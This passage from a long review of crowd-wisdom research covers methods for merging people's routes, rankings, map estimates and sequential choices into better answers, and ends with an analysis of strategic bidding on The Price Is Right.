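| Tour, 30 points | 8.116 | 0.000 | 0.422 (2) | 0.000 (0) |
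| Tour, 60 points | 10.193 | 0.859 | 0.234 (0) | 4.137 (10) |
| Tour, 90 points | 9.596 | 1.404 | 0.000 (0) | 4.236 (11) |
| **All three tours** | 9.302 | 2.386 | 0.219 (0) | 2.791 (1) |

Merging the links easily beat the average member and most members on all six problems. But on each tree problem, at least one person did better than the merged tree. The crowd came first only on the three-problem average, with 0.593% against 0.644% for the best individual, because the people who won one problem did less well on the others. Three problems are too few to put much weight on a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

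The result for tours is much stronger. The merged tours were shorter than every individual's on the 60- and 90-point problems, and on the 90-point problem the program found the shortest possible tour, which none of the 101 people did. The best individual tours on each problem averaged 0.75% above the optimal length, more than three times as far above it as the merged tours.

The 60-point tree is the method's clearest failure. The merged tree was 1.41% longer than the shortest possible tree, 21 people drew a shorter one, and even the most typical individual tree was better. Yi and colleagues do not explain why, but the program would have swapped a wrong link for the right one if more people had drawn the right one. At least as many people must therefore have drawn each wrong link as drew the right one, so the crowd lost because many people made the same mistakes.

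Small crowds did nearly as well as large ones. Yi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of participants at each of several sizes and merged the answers in each sample. For trees, six people were enough for the aggregate to come close to the best person in the sample, and on average only about one member did better. For tours, the aggregate of 12 people roughly matched or beat both the best person in the sample and the best of all 101. Very small crowds do worse partly because their votes are tied more often. In a sample of three or four people, many trees can have the same total agreement but very different lengths, and the program has no basis for choosing between them.

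### Two limits on the result

The 0.219% for tours probably overstates how well the method works, because the settings behind it, b₁ = 2.8 and b₂ = 3.2, were the ones that gave the shortest tours on the three problems in the table. The result for trees does not have this weakness. Yi and colleagues report that other settings gave results as bad as 5.590% above optimal overall, which is better than the average person but more than twice as far from optimal as the best person. On the 90-point problem, the worst setting gave 13.839%, which is worse than the average person. Someone using the method on a real problem, where the shortest route is unknown, could not pick the settings by looking at the results.

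The analysis of crowd size used b₁ = b₂ = 3, the settings that had worked best for the Adelaide volunteers on different problems, and the crowd still matched or beat the best individual. A sensible curve may therefore work fairly well on new problems. But both studies tuned the curve to their own data, and the best settings differed. The Adelaide tours were shortest with b₁ at least as large as b₂, and the later tours were shortest with b₁ slightly smaller than b₂. The tree method has no settings to tune.

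The other limit is that software already solves these problems exactly, so nobody needs a crowd for them. Given the locations of the points, Prim's algorithm finds the shortest tree. Yan and colleagues used a program called Concorde to find the shortest tour for each of their 150,000 problems and prove that it was the shortest. Concorde has solved problems with as many as 85,900 cities. The experiments show that people's answers contain enough information to rebuild a nearly perfect route, but they do not show that asking people is a good way to get one.

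### A task that no algorithm can solve

Yi and colleagues reply that merging would be useful where there is no length or other quantity to minimise. To test this, they ran a memory experiment with 30 volunteers in California. Each volunteer looked at a tree connecting 25 points for 10 seconds, looked at an empty frame for another 10 seconds, and then tried to redraw the tree on the bare points. There were 24 trees, plus some for practice. The correct answer was the tree they had seen, which cannot be computed from the positions of the points.

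The same merging method, again using only data on which points people had linked, recovered 85.1% of the links. This matched the best volunteer's score over the whole experiment, while the average volunteer scored 74.5%. Of the 24 links in each tree, the crowd got about 20 right and the average person about 18. The most typical individual answer had 79.3% right, and four volunteers did better than that.

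| Length of the original tree | Average person | Best person | Merged links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% above the shortest | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.896 |
| 5–10% above | 0.726 | 0.828 | 0.841 |
| 10–15% above | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.815 |
| All trees | 0.745 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

According to the paper's text, the crowd beat its best member on both of the harder sets, but the paper's table, reproduced here, shows this only for the middle set. The safer reading is that the crowd matched its best member.

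The task was also easier for an algorithm than it seems. To make the trees easy to remember, the experimenters chose ones not much longer than the shortest possible tree. A program that had never seen the originals and drew the shortest tree each time would have got 79% of the links right, more than most of the volunteers. The crowd's real contribution is the six percentage points it scored above that, which must have come from memory. Different people remembered different parts of each tree, and merging their answers combined those parts.

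Neuroscientists do similar work when they trace nerve cells through stacks of electron microscope images. Nerve cells branch, and no formula gives their true shape. In *3-dimensional electron microscopic imaging of the zebrafish olfactory bulb*, three people traced each cell separately, and a program merged the stretches where their tracings agreed. An expert examined each disagreement, usually asked two more people to trace the disputed stretch, and rarely overruled the tracers. For *Large-volume en-bloc staining for electron microscopy-based connectomics*, seven trained people traced branches from 116 starting points, and the researchers used how much they agreed to predict how accuracy would improve with more tracers.

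These programs use the location of each tracing, so they have more information than the program that merged the memory drawings. In *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila*, for instance, points from two tracings count as consistent if they lie within 600 nanometres of each other. Four people independently traced six fruit fly neurons, and their merged tracing served as the standard for checking another method. This is a practical use of a crowd of trained people, but it doesn't show whether the merged tracing was better than the best tracer's, because there was nothing more reliable to compare them with.

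Splitting answers into parts, combining the parts and rebuilding a whole answer is also a general technique for merging complicated labels from many people. Among other things, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) applies it to boxes that people draw around objects in pictures, by averaging their coordinates. Boxes are much easier to merge than tours because the average of several valid boxes is always a valid box.

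### Crowds of computer-generated tours

Computer programs can generate the routes as well as combine them. Many search methods for hard problems involve chance, so repeated runs produce different tours that are decent but imperfect. Yampolskiy and EL-Barkouky (2011), in *Wisdom of artificial crowds algorithm for solving NP-hard problems*, proposed merging these tours and reported answers 6% to 9% better than the search method alone produced.

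This research uses a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with a population of random tours, combines pairs of them into new tours, makes occasional random changes, and favours the shorter tours in each generation. In *Wisdom of Artificial Crowds*, Yampolskiy, Ashby and Hassan (2012) then built an agreement matrix from the final population. Their program starts with the most common link and repeatedly follows the most common link to an unvisited city. If there is none, it goes to the nearest unvisited city. This is quicker than searching for the best whole tour, but an early choice can force a poor link later, and the program needs to know the distances.

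The researchers tested merging on six problems with between 11 and 222 cities, running the genetic algorithm ten times on each. Where merging helped, it improved the result by 3% to 10%. It often did not help on small problems, because the genetic algorithm had converged and nearly all the tours in the population were the same, so their errors could not cancel. To address this, the researchers either stopped the algorithm before it converged or pooled the populations from separate runs. Merging worked more consistently on pooled populations for the larger problems.

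Yampolskiy and colleagues point out that merging can never hurt, since the user can discard the merged tour if it is longer than the best one in the population. This holds only because a computer can measure every tour. Yi and colleagues had chosen not to measure the tours, and no such measurement is possible in a task like the memory experiment. Measuring also lets the program merge only the shortest tours. The best number to include varied from problem to problem, and no single rule worked for all of them.

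Lowrance, Abdelwahab and Yampolskiy later compared several ways of merging tours in *Evolution of a metaheuristic for aggregating wisdom from artificial crowds*. Giving members different weights and enlarging the crowd step by step raised the chance of beating the best individual tour by 51% compared with earlier methods.

These studies compare against a fairly simple genetic algorithm, and much better ones exist. Liu (2014), in *A Powerful Genetic Algorithm for Traveling Salesman Problem*, found very good tours of up to 16,862 cities by building good combinations of the parents' links into the search. A 3% to 10% gain over a weak method on 222 cities is evidence that merging extracts something useful from a varied population, but it doesn't show that merging is a competitive way to plan routes.

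### Later tests with people

Researchers have done surprisingly little follow-up with human solvers. The closest experiment used jigsaw puzzles. In *Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had people work on the same puzzle at separate computers. Whenever a player joined two pieces, the program added that link to a shared graph, which combined all the players' opinions about which pieces were neighbours. The program then used the graph to suggest links to each player, who could accept or reject them. Groups of two to ten players finished 31% to 65% faster on average than the best single players.

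That is a success against a demanding standard, but the experiment differs from merging finished routes in two ways. The players' answers were not independent, because each player received suggestions based on the others' work. The experiment also measured speed instead of quality, since every group continued until somebody completed the puzzle. Ten people who divide up a search should finish sooner than one, even if none of their errors cancel out.

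Other projects have turned route problems into games. Zelinka and Das (2020), in *Gamesourcing*, let people move through a maze whose paths represented a travelling salesperson problem, and compared the players as a group with algorithms modelled on ant trails. They concluded that such games could help a computer search for better tours. Dumnić, Dupljanin and colleagues (2019), in *PathGame*, collected more than 16,000 tours from people playing against the clock to study human strategies.

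The 20.8 million tours from China would allow a much better test of merging than the original one. With about 139 tours for each of 150,000 problems, researchers could choose the shape of the cost curve on some of the problems and measure its performance on the rest. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on the tours rather than merging them, and had it generate the tours it rated most probable, which should reflect what people have in common. Those tours shared 57.5% of their links with a typical person's tour, compared with 50% between two people's tours.

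The network's tours also consistently followed the outer edge of the set of cities less closely than the shortest tours did, and they contained more pairs of links that could be exchanged to save distance. The network itself may have caused some of these flaws. But if people's tours share them, adding more tours to the agreement matrix will not remove them.

Even this data set could not show whether merging beats the best member on small problems. For 10, 12 and 15 cities, the best human tour of each problem was on average within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, so a merged tour could barely improve on it. At 24 cities, the best human tours were only 0.3% too long. Testing the advantage that the crowd showed on 60 and 90 points, where no individual found the shortest tour, requires problems of that size.

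## Combining rankings and sequences of choices

The parts of a ranking, like those of a route, constrain one another. Someone who places A before B and B before C has also placed A before C. The number of possible rankings also grows very fast as items are added. Ten items have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, and the first 44 American presidents have about 3 × 10⁵⁴.

Researchers usually score a ranking by its *Kendall distance* from the correct order, which is the number of pairs of items the ranking puts in the wrong order. This is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbouring items needed to correct the ranking. For ten items, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect ranking to 45 for a complete reversal, and random rankings average 22.5.

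### Adding up positions

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that can also combine people's knowledge. An item gets one point for every item that each person ranks below it, and sorting the items by total points across people gives the combined ranking.

Suppose three people try to put four presidents in the order they served (Adams, Jefferson, Monroe, Jackson). The first person swaps Jefferson and Monroe, the second swaps Adams and Jefferson, and the third swaps Monroe and Jackson.

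| President | First person's points | Second person's points | Third person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Jefferson | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Monroe | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Jackson | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals give the right order, although none of the three people did. Each person got a different pair wrong, and the other two outvoted them.

Sorting by Borda points gives the same order as sorting by average position, so the circular rankings described earlier still end in a tie. The method also counts everyone equally, so a person who has never heard of Monroe has as much influence on Monroe's position as a historian does.

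### Models of how people rank

Another approach starts with a theory of how people produce rankings and works backwards to the order they were trying to report. The *Thurstonian model*, based on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s, assumes that each item has a true position on a hidden scale. If the items are presidents, for example, the position could be the date each took office. In the model, people perceive each position with random error that follows a bell curve, then rank the items by their perceived positions.

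If two items are a distance d apart and a person's errors have a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the person reverses them is

Φ(−d / (σ√2)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because both items are perceived with error. For items one unit apart, someone with a σ of 0.5 reverses them 8% of the time, and someone with a σ of 2 does so 36% of the time.

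Without using the right answer, a computer program then tries many combinations of positions and error sizes, and favours those that would make people's actual rankings most probable. The aggregate ranking is the order of the estimated positions.

The *Mallows model* has no hidden line, only a central order. The probability that someone gives a ranking y is

e^(−θd) / Ψ,

where d is the Kendall distance between y and the central order, θ controls how quickly rankings become less likely with distance, and Ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each extra swap halves the probability. With three items, people then give the central order 38% of the time, each of the two orders one swap away 19% of the time, and the complete reversal 5% of the time. The best estimate of the central order is the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's rankings, which makes it a kind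 of median.

Steyvers and colleagues added guessers to both models because some of their students knew nothing about some topics. In the Mallows version, a guesser is equally likely to give any of the 3,628,800 possible orders. The program estimates who was guessing and gives those people's rankings little weight.

### How the combined rankings did

The students' 17 tasks had ten items each and covered subjects such as city populations, film release dates and the Ten Commandments. The table gives averages over all the tasks.

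| Method | Distance from the right order | Students it matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstonian model | 7.29 | 84.8% |
| Mallows model | 7.29 | 85.1% |
| Borda count | 7.47 | 85.3% |
| Most common order | 9.67 | 68.2% |
| Best student over all tasks | 7.8 | – |
| Average student | 13.3 | – |

Both models and the Borda count did better than the best student, by about half a swap per task or less. The models beat the Borda count by even less, three swaps in total over 17 tasks. On almost every task, at least one student beat the crowd, though it was not the same student each time.

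The crowd did well only where the students knew something. On a list of Oscar-winning films, the Thurstonian order was one swap from perfect. On teams' Super Bowl appearances, it was 16 swaps away, compared with 18.6 for the average student. The most common order was exactly right for the holidays and presidents lists, because several students had got those lists right.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the Mallows model may suit lists with no natural scale, such as the Ten Commandments or the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, but their results hardly support this. The Mallows order was one swap closer to the correct order than the Thurstonian order was for the commandments, and one swap further from it for the amendments.

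In *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (2014), Lee, Steyvers and Miller extended the comparison to 23 data sets. They reused the 17 tasks and added new participants and tasks, including one in which 26 students ordered 44 presidents using cards on a table. They also asked students to predict the final order of teams in American football and in two basketball conferences, and of contestants on the reality show Survivor.

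Both the Thurstonian model and the Borda count typically beat 80% to 90% of participants. The model was usually slightly better, and it beat the Borda count on all four prediction tasks. For the 32 football teams, it beat every participant. Lee and colleagues call the evidence for the model's advantage "far from definitive", which is fair because most of the tasks are the same ones as before and there are only four prediction tasks.

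### Finding the accurate people without an answer key

The 2014 model gives each person their own σ, so it estimates each person's accuracy as well as a combined ranking. People with a small estimated σ have more influence on the combined ranking.

The model estimates the combined ranking and each person's σ from how closely people's rankings agree. Two people who guess at random have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of giving the same order of ten items. If a group of people give nearly the same ranking, they are probably drawing on a common source, which the model assumes is the truth. The combined ranking is therefore close to the group's, and σ is small for its members and large for people whose rankings are far from theirs.

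This worked surprisingly well. The correlation between people's estimated σ and their actual distance from the right order was above 0.90 on many of the general-knowledge tasks, though it fell to 0.47 for ordering materials by hardness. The correlation was about 0.85 for three of the prediction tasks and 0.48 for Survivor. *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (Lee, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012) reports that such estimates are also better than people's own ratings of their expertise.

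The method fails when people agree because they share a mistake. Lee and colleagues suspect that some students ranked the basketball teams by how large their cities were or how familiar their names sounded. Suppose 30 people do this and only 10 know how well the teams are playing. The 30 will agree closely, the model will rate them as the experts, and its answer may be worse than a plain Borda count. On three tasks (Super Bowl appearances, European cities and the Ten Commandments), the model did significantly worse than a sizeable group of participants, although Lee and colleagues do not show that shared mistakes were the reason.

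One suggestion is to allow for more than one hidden order, so that a program can separate people into camps. That would reveal the disagreement, but rankings alone would not show which camp was right. Another approach is to ask people what they think others will answer. People who know the truth often also know the popular mistake and expect others to make it, while people who make the mistake rarely expect others to know better. The right answer may therefore be more popular than people predicted. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* uses such predictions to deal with errors that come from shared information. The *SP-Rank* data set (2026) contains both people's rankings and their predictions of others' rankings. In tests on this data, methods that used both recovered the true order substantially better than methods that used only the rankings, for full lists and for subsets.

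### Letting people choose what to rank

Someone who must rank all 44 presidents has to place Millard Fillmore, even if only by guessing. *The wisdom of the crowd when people choose what they rank* (Lee and Montgomery, 2023) proposed letting people leave out items they would have to guess at. In an earlier experiment with trivia questions, crowds were more accurate when people chose which questions to answer.

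The Thurstonian model needs little change to handle partial rankings. Each person's ranking provides evidence only about the items in it, and items ranked by several people connect the partial rankings into one list. Montgomery (2024), in *Leveraging Diversity to Improve the Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested this on ten American cities, ordered by population, and on the presidents. In one experiment, 62 people ranked subsets she assigned. In another, 194 students ranked only the items they were confident about, with a minimum of two. The table compares these results with the complete rankings from 2014.

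| What people ranked | Cities: people | Cities: distance (maximum 45) | Presidents: people | Presidents: distance (maximum 946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 142 | 8 | 26 | 37 |
| Assigned subsets | 62 | 9 | 62 | 55 |
| Items they chose | 194 | 7 | 194 | 2 |

When students chose which presidents to rank, their combined list of all 44 was two swaps from perfect. Nearly everyone included Washington, Lincoln and Obama, while few included Fillmore or Chester Arthur. The median student ranked 14 presidents and only eight students ranked all 44, so most of the list came from people who each knew part of it.

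It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choice. Montgomery points out that the groups differed in size and in how she and the earlier researchers recruited them. The 194 students also made more placements in total than the 26 who ranked every president, probably more than twice as many. The assigned subsets had another disadvantage, because some people ranked presidents only within political parties and others only within historical periods, and the second group provided no evidence about which period came first. For the cities, where there was much less to leave out, the three methods gave nearly the same result. A fair test would randomly assign people from one population to rank everything or to choose what to rank.

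### Asking for an order and a number

People can also express the same knowledge as both a ranking and a set of numerical estimates. For *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues asked 600 online workers to rank pictures by how many dots they contained, then guess the number in each. Every set had 30 pictures with 50 to 79 dots each, but each person saw only two, three, five or six pictures from a set.

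Half of the workers guessed the numbers while looking at the pictures in the order they had just ranked them. The others saw the pictures one at a time, in random order. The researchers turned each person's guesses into a second ranking and combined it with the first, using either the Borda count or a program that searched for the order and numbers closest to everyone's answers.

Seeing the pictures separately made people contradict themselves more but made the crowd much more accurate. In the five-picture task, the search program's combined order of all 30 pictures had 16% of the pairs the wrong way round when it used 30 people who had seen the pictures separately, and 34% when it used 300 people who had seen them together. People who could see their earlier order tended to choose numbers that fitted it, so their second answer repeated the mistakes in their first instead of offsetting them.

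Asking one person for both an order and numbers also gave more accurate results than asking two people for one each. In the three-picture task, when 100 people gave both, their combined order had a median of 14% of pairs wrong. The median was 18% when 100 people gave only orders and another 100 gave only numbers, and 15% when each of those groups had 150 people.

The search program did best with small crowds, but it sometimes needed up to ten hours to find the best answer, so the researchers stopped it after ten minutes. The Borda count took less than a second and was nearly as accurate with large crowds. With 300 people who had seen the pictures separately, the Borda count got 3.8% of pairs wrong in the five-picture task, compared with 4.3% for the program. Nobody ordered all 30 pictures alone, so these results compare ways of asking people and combining their answers, not crowds with individuals.

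### Finding cities on a blank map

People's knowledge of places is patchy, like their knowledge of presidents. In *Where's Waldo, Ohio?*, Montgomery, Baldini and colleagues (2024) asked 50 Americans to mark 48 cities, the largest in each state except Alaska and Hawaii, on a map of North America without state or national borders. After marking each point, participants drew a circle around it large enough to be certain that it contained the city, but only 64% of the circles did.

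Points on a map are easy to combine because the average of their coordinates is always another point. The average point for each city was more accurate than most people's points, and so was an average that gave more weight to people who had drawn small circles. But both methods assume that a person's knowledge matters in the same way for every city, except for differences indicated by the circles.

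Montgomery and colleagues compared these averages with 12 statistical models. Each model assumes that people's points scatter around the city's true location in an oval, since people can be more accurate in one direction than the other. For example, the coast helps people place Jacksonville from east to west but not from north to south. The models differ in whether cities vary in difficulty, whether the circles are used as evidence, and whether accuracy is the same for everyone, varies between people, or also varies from city to city for the same person.

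Models that allowed people to differ did better than models that did not, and allowing a person's accuracy to vary by city generally helped a little more. The best model missed by 4% of the map's height on average, compared with 13% for the average participant, though one participant missed by only 3.3%. The researchers identified the best of the 12 models by scoring them against the true locations, which exaggerates how well someone would do if they had to choose a model beforehand. The general pattern is more convincing because it also appeared in data from 228 people who located 57 European cities.

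The city-by-city improvement suggests that different people knew different parts of the map, much as the volunteers in the memory experiment remembered different parts of each tree. Montgomery and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw puzzle. It is unclear why people knew some parts better than others, since their estimated accuracy for particular cities was almost the same in states they had lived in or often visited as in other states.

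### Why following the majority can fail

Some problems require a series of choices, each of which affects what a person faces next. Thomas, Coon and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Wisdom of the Crowd for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found that combining people's choices by following the majority at every step works poorly in two well-known tasks of this kind.

One is the balloon task, in which each pump adds a dollar to a balloon's value but may burst it, leaving the player with nothing. The player can bank the money at any time. In *Leveraging Cognitive Models for the Wisdom of Crowds in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Bugbee, McDonald and Gonzalez describe data from 56 people who each played 50 balloons with a 10% chance of bursting at every pump and 50 with a 20% chance. In simulations, the best stopping point was 10 pumps for the first kind and 4 for the second.

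The majority goes wrong because cautious people leave the vote. Suppose five people intend to bank after 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 pumps.

| Pumps so far | Bank–pump votes if people leave after banking | Bank–pump votes if they keep voting to bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 6 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| 8 | 1–2 | 3–2, so the crowd banks |
| 12 | 1–1 | – |
| 20 | 1–0 | – |

If people leave after banking, the crowd pumps at least 12 times, or 20 times if a tie means another pump. If each pump has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, it survives 8 pumps 43% of the time but 20 pumps only 12% of the time. The five people start with a wide range of views, but by the end the boldest decides alone, which Thomas and colleagues describe as a loss of the diversity that crowd wisdom depends on.

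Bugbee and colleagues say that the 2021 analysis removed people once they had banked. When they instead counted those people as continuing to vote for banking, the majority earned more than the average participant at both burst rates. Part of the failure in the balloon task therefore came from how the votes were counted.

That correction does not work for the other task, the *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A player who banks a balloon is clearly against pumping it further, but one who tries a different machine on the second turn hasn't shown what they would do in the crowd's position. With two machines, each turn has four possible results (either machine, win or lose), so eight turns have 65,536 possible histories. Lee, Coon and colleagues point out in *Model-based wisdom of the crowd for sequential decisions*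 that even in a large crowd, nobody will have met some situations, so there are no choices to combine. When some players have met a situation, their own choices led them there, so they are not a fair sample of the crowd.

The solution is to model each person separately. For the balloon task, the model uses a person's choices to estimate their willingness to take risks and their belief about the chance of bursting, which together determine how many pumps they aim for. The model can then predict what that person would do in any situation, including ones they never reached. Everyone therefore has a vote at every step, and the crowd follows the majority of the predicted choices. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve the Wisdom of the Crowd* describes this as making the crowd more diverse by adding judgments that nobody observed.

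Thomas and colleagues report that the modelled crowds did well in both tasks and in a third, *optimal stopping*, where a player sees options one at a time and tries to stop at the best. In the version that Bugbee and colleagues analysed, players tried to choose the heaviest of four or eight cats. Following the actual majority also beat the average participant in this version, perhaps because a crowd has less time to lose its variety in such short sequences.

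The modelled crowds can also play new problems for which there are no human choices, but their predictions are only as good as the models. The balloon model assumes that people keep the same target throughout and learn nothing from burst balloons. Bugbee and colleagues instead simulated 56 players who learned from experience, without fitting them to anyone's choices. The simulated majority behaved much like the human majority. On one balloon, the human crowd banked after four pumps and the simulated crowd after three. The simulated crowd earned more than the modelled crowd of Thomas and colleagues when the chance of bursting was 20%, and slightly less when it was 10%.

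## How contestants bid on The Price Is Right

Contestants on The Price Is Right also choose in sequence, so later contestants can respond to earlier bids. In the opening round, four contestants bid aloud on a prize, such as an oven or a drum set. The closest bid that does not exceed the retail price wins. If all four bid too high, they bid again. The winner goes on to other games, while the three losers stay for the next prize and a new contestant joins them.

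### Why a bid need not state a belief

Suppose the first three contestants bid $700, $800 and $900. The fourth has only four sensible bids.

| Fourth player's bid | Prices at which it wins |
|---|---|
| $1 | $1 to $699 |
| $701 | $701 to $799 |
| $801 | $801 to $899 |
| $901 | $901 and above |

Any other bid wins at fewer prices than $801. For example, a bid of $850 wins from $850 to $899, but $801 also wins from $801 to $849. The best bid is the one whose winning range is most likely to contain the actual price.

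Someone who is fairly sure that the prize costs about $650 should bid $1. The best bid can also be higher than the contestant's estimate, so someone whose best guess is $880 may do best with $901. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $150, a bid of $901 has a 45% chance of winning, compared with 25% for $801, because no other contestant has bid more than $900.

Earlier bidders have to be more careful, because a later player can top their bids by a dollar. *A Probability Model for Strategic Bidding on The Price is Right* (Kvam, 2018) considers a third player who has heard bids of $820 and $850 and thinks the prize costs $800. If nobody else were left to bid, $1 would be best, since it would win at every price below $820. But the fourth player could then bid $2. In Kvam's simulations, the third player does best by bidding $768, which allows for some error without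 leaving the fourth player a wide gap to exploit.

In *The Price is Right*, Kvam (2019) lists similar rules for the other positions. A second player who thinks the prize is worth more than the first bid should bid only about a third of the way from that bid to their own estimate. For example, if the first bid is $600, a second player who thinks the prize costs $900 should bid about $704. If everyone follows these rules, the fourth player wins about 57% of simulated games and the first player about 7%. The simulations assume that the four players judge the price independently, but real contestants do not.

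The penalty for going over affects guesses even when contestants can't hear each other's. In *Guessing games*, Mendes and Morrison (2014) analyse a version in which two people simultaneously guess a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to guess at random, with a probability of 1/√(1 − x) − 1 of guessing below x. This probability reaches 1 at x = 0.75, so a player using this strategy never guesses higher, although the number is above 0.75 a quarter of the time.

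### Who wins

For his 2019 paper, Kvam collected 903 games from the 2000–2001 season.

| Bidding position | Games won | Bids that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.2% | 68% |
| Second | 17.1% | 68% |
| Third | 17.9% | 67% |
| Fourth | 41% | 74% |

In the remaining 7.9% of games, everyone overbid.

The fourth players could have won more often by ignoring the prize and always bidding a dollar more than the highest earlier bid. This would have won the 48.8% of games in which the first three bids were all too low. Ben Blatt, a writer for Slate, did the same calculation for 1,500 later games and got 54%, according to The Billfold's *Game Theory and 'The Price is Right'* (2013). NBC DFW reports that Justin Bergner, who studied hundreds of episodes from seasons 47 and 48 for a book on the show, found that last bidders still won only 41% of games, though they won 64% of those in which they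 bid highest.

If four people independently bid what they thought the prize cost, and each bid was as likely to be too high as too low, the second-lowest bid would win most often, but Kvam's data look very different.

| Winning bid | Independent, unbiased bids | Actual games |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15.1% |
| Second-lowest | 37.5% | 15.4% |
| Third-lowest | 25% | 13.7% |
| Highest | 6.25% | 47.8% |
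| None, because all were too high | 6.25% | 7.9% |

A general habit of bidding low explains only part of the difference. If each player had underbid just as often, but independently of the others, the first three bids would all have been too low in 31% of games instead of 48.8%, and all four players would have overbid in less than 1% of games instead of 7.9%. Contestants' errors on a given prize tend to go in the same direction, which limits how much averaging can help.

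### Why contestants pass up better bids

Fourth players often make bids they could easily improve. The Billfold describes a last bidder named Margie who guessed $1,150 for an oven after others had bid $1,050 and $1,200. A bid of $1,051 would have won at every price where hers could win, and at 99 others. In Kvam's data, the fourth player bid under $10 or within $10 of an earlier bid in only 60% of games.

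Economists had noticed this behaviour by the early 1990s. Bennett and Hickman, in *Rationality and the ‘price is right’*, found that a simple strategy would have done better than the contestants, who kept making mistakes despite the valuable prizes. Berk, Hughson and Vandezande (1996), in *The Price Is Right, but Are the Bids?*, also found that contestants used clearly poor strategies, and developed rules of thumb that explained the bids better than rational choice theory did. Both studies found that contestants improved with experience, which they can gain because losers stay on to bid for the next prize.

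Some contestants may know that the better bid is a dollar more than another player's but think it rude, because it leaves that player almost no chance of winning. Kvam suspects that contestants do not want to look ruthless in front of an audience. But Berk and colleagues found no evidence that concern for fairness significantly changed the bidding.

In *Bidding behavior in the price is right game* (2004), Paul Healy and Charles Noussair tested this explanation in a laboratory. Their participants played 50 rounds, either face to face or anonymously by computer, and bid much as contestants do on television. According to Healy's non-technical summary of the experiment, fourth bidders topped earlier bids by the minimum much more often when they were anonymous, and tended to leave a gap when they were face to face. Players cut each other off frequently in some groups and almost never in others,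 but Healy and Noussair found no evidence that they retaliated against particular people.

This is better evidence on courtesy than the television data, because the experimenters could control whether players knew one another's identities. It suggests that courtesy affects bids, at least in a laboratory. The game's difficulty also affects them. Players improved slightly over the 50 rounds, and they came much closer to the theoretical strategy when there were three bidders instead of four or when the bidding did not restart after everyone went over.

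### How bids follow prices

First bids give the clearest view of what contestants know about prices, because the first player has no earlier bid to react to. Kvam fitted a straight line to the 903 first bids:

average first bid = $559.80 + 0.32 × retail price.

Each extra $100 in price therefore raised the average first bid by only $32.

| Retail price | Average first bid, from the line | Error |
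|---|---|---|
| $500 | $720 | $220 too high |
| $823 | $823 | None |
| $1,000 | $880 | $120 too low |
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 too low |

Contestants overestimated cheap prizes and underestimated expensive ones. People who knew roughly what prizes on the show cost, but little about the particular prize, would bid this way because they would stay close to a typical price. Individual bids also varied widely around the line, with a standard deviation of $384.

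Good strategy explains very little of the underbidding. In Kvam's model, the ideal first bid is 2.5% below the player's own estimate, but the average first bid on a $2,000 prize was 40% too low. The rest must come from wrong estimates or too much caution. Bergner blames caution, saying early bidders worry about going over and forget that a low bid has little chance of winning. He advises the first three players to raise their planned bids by about 10%.

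Kvam reports that first players who bid within $50 of the ideal amount won 25.3% of their games, compared with 16.2% for all first players. This is weak evidence that better strategy helped them. Kvam could not observe what players believed a prize was worth, so he estimated it by adding the average underbid for a prize of that price to each player's bid. By this method, a first bid counts as close to ideal mainly when the average underbid is close to zero, as it is for prizes of roughly $780 to $930. First players may have won more of those games simply because they judged prizes in that range better.

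### Five decades of low bids

Bids have fallen further below retail prices since the show's early years. Jonathan Hartley's *Inattention and Prices Over Time* (2019) examines bids from 1972 to 2019, about 120,000 in all, according to CinemaBlend's *Price Is Right Contestants Have Apparently Gotten Worse Over Time*. Quartz reports that the typical bid was about 8% too low in the 1970s and more than 20% too low in the 2010s, when the decline levelled off.

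Hartley thinks people now pay less attention to prices. Inflation was high and unstable in the 1970s and 1980s, which gave shoppers a reason to notice what things cost. Online competition has since made prices more similar across sellers, so shoppers gain less by comparing them, and they have many more products to keep track of. In Marketplace's *The price is never right anymore* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, who teaches pricing at the University of Chicago, adds that constant discounts make it hard to say what a product's regular price is.

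These explanations are plausible, but the trend does not prove that shoppers know less. Quartz notes that the show's products or contestants may have changed. CinemaBlend describes a fan, Ted Slauson, who noticed in the 1970s and 1980s that the show often repeated prizes, so he memorised their prices. If the producers later varied the prizes more, the game became harder. More expensive prizes could have had a similar effect, since Kvam's first bidders underestimated those the most. Strategy may also have changed. More $1 bids would lower the typical bid even if contestants' beliefs about prices stayed the same.

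### Why averaging the bids fails

Strategic bidding is the easiest problem to correct. Suppose the fourth player in the opening example thinks the prize costs $650 and bids $1, while the other three bid what they believe. The mean of the four beliefs is $762.50, but the mean of the four bids is $600.25. The median bid, $750, is much less affected by the $1. A statistical model could also use the rules of the game to interpret each bid. A $1 bid after $700, $800 and $900 suggests that the player thinks the price is below $700, so the model can replace the $1 with a range of likely beliefs.

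Players' reactions to earlier bids are harder to correct for. In one of Kvam's games, the four contestants bid $1,000, $1,001, $1,002 and $1,003 for a prize worth $1,030. The last three bids reveal little except that those players thought the price was probably higher than the bids they had heard. A formula can give such bids less weight, but it cannot recover the estimates the players might have given in private.

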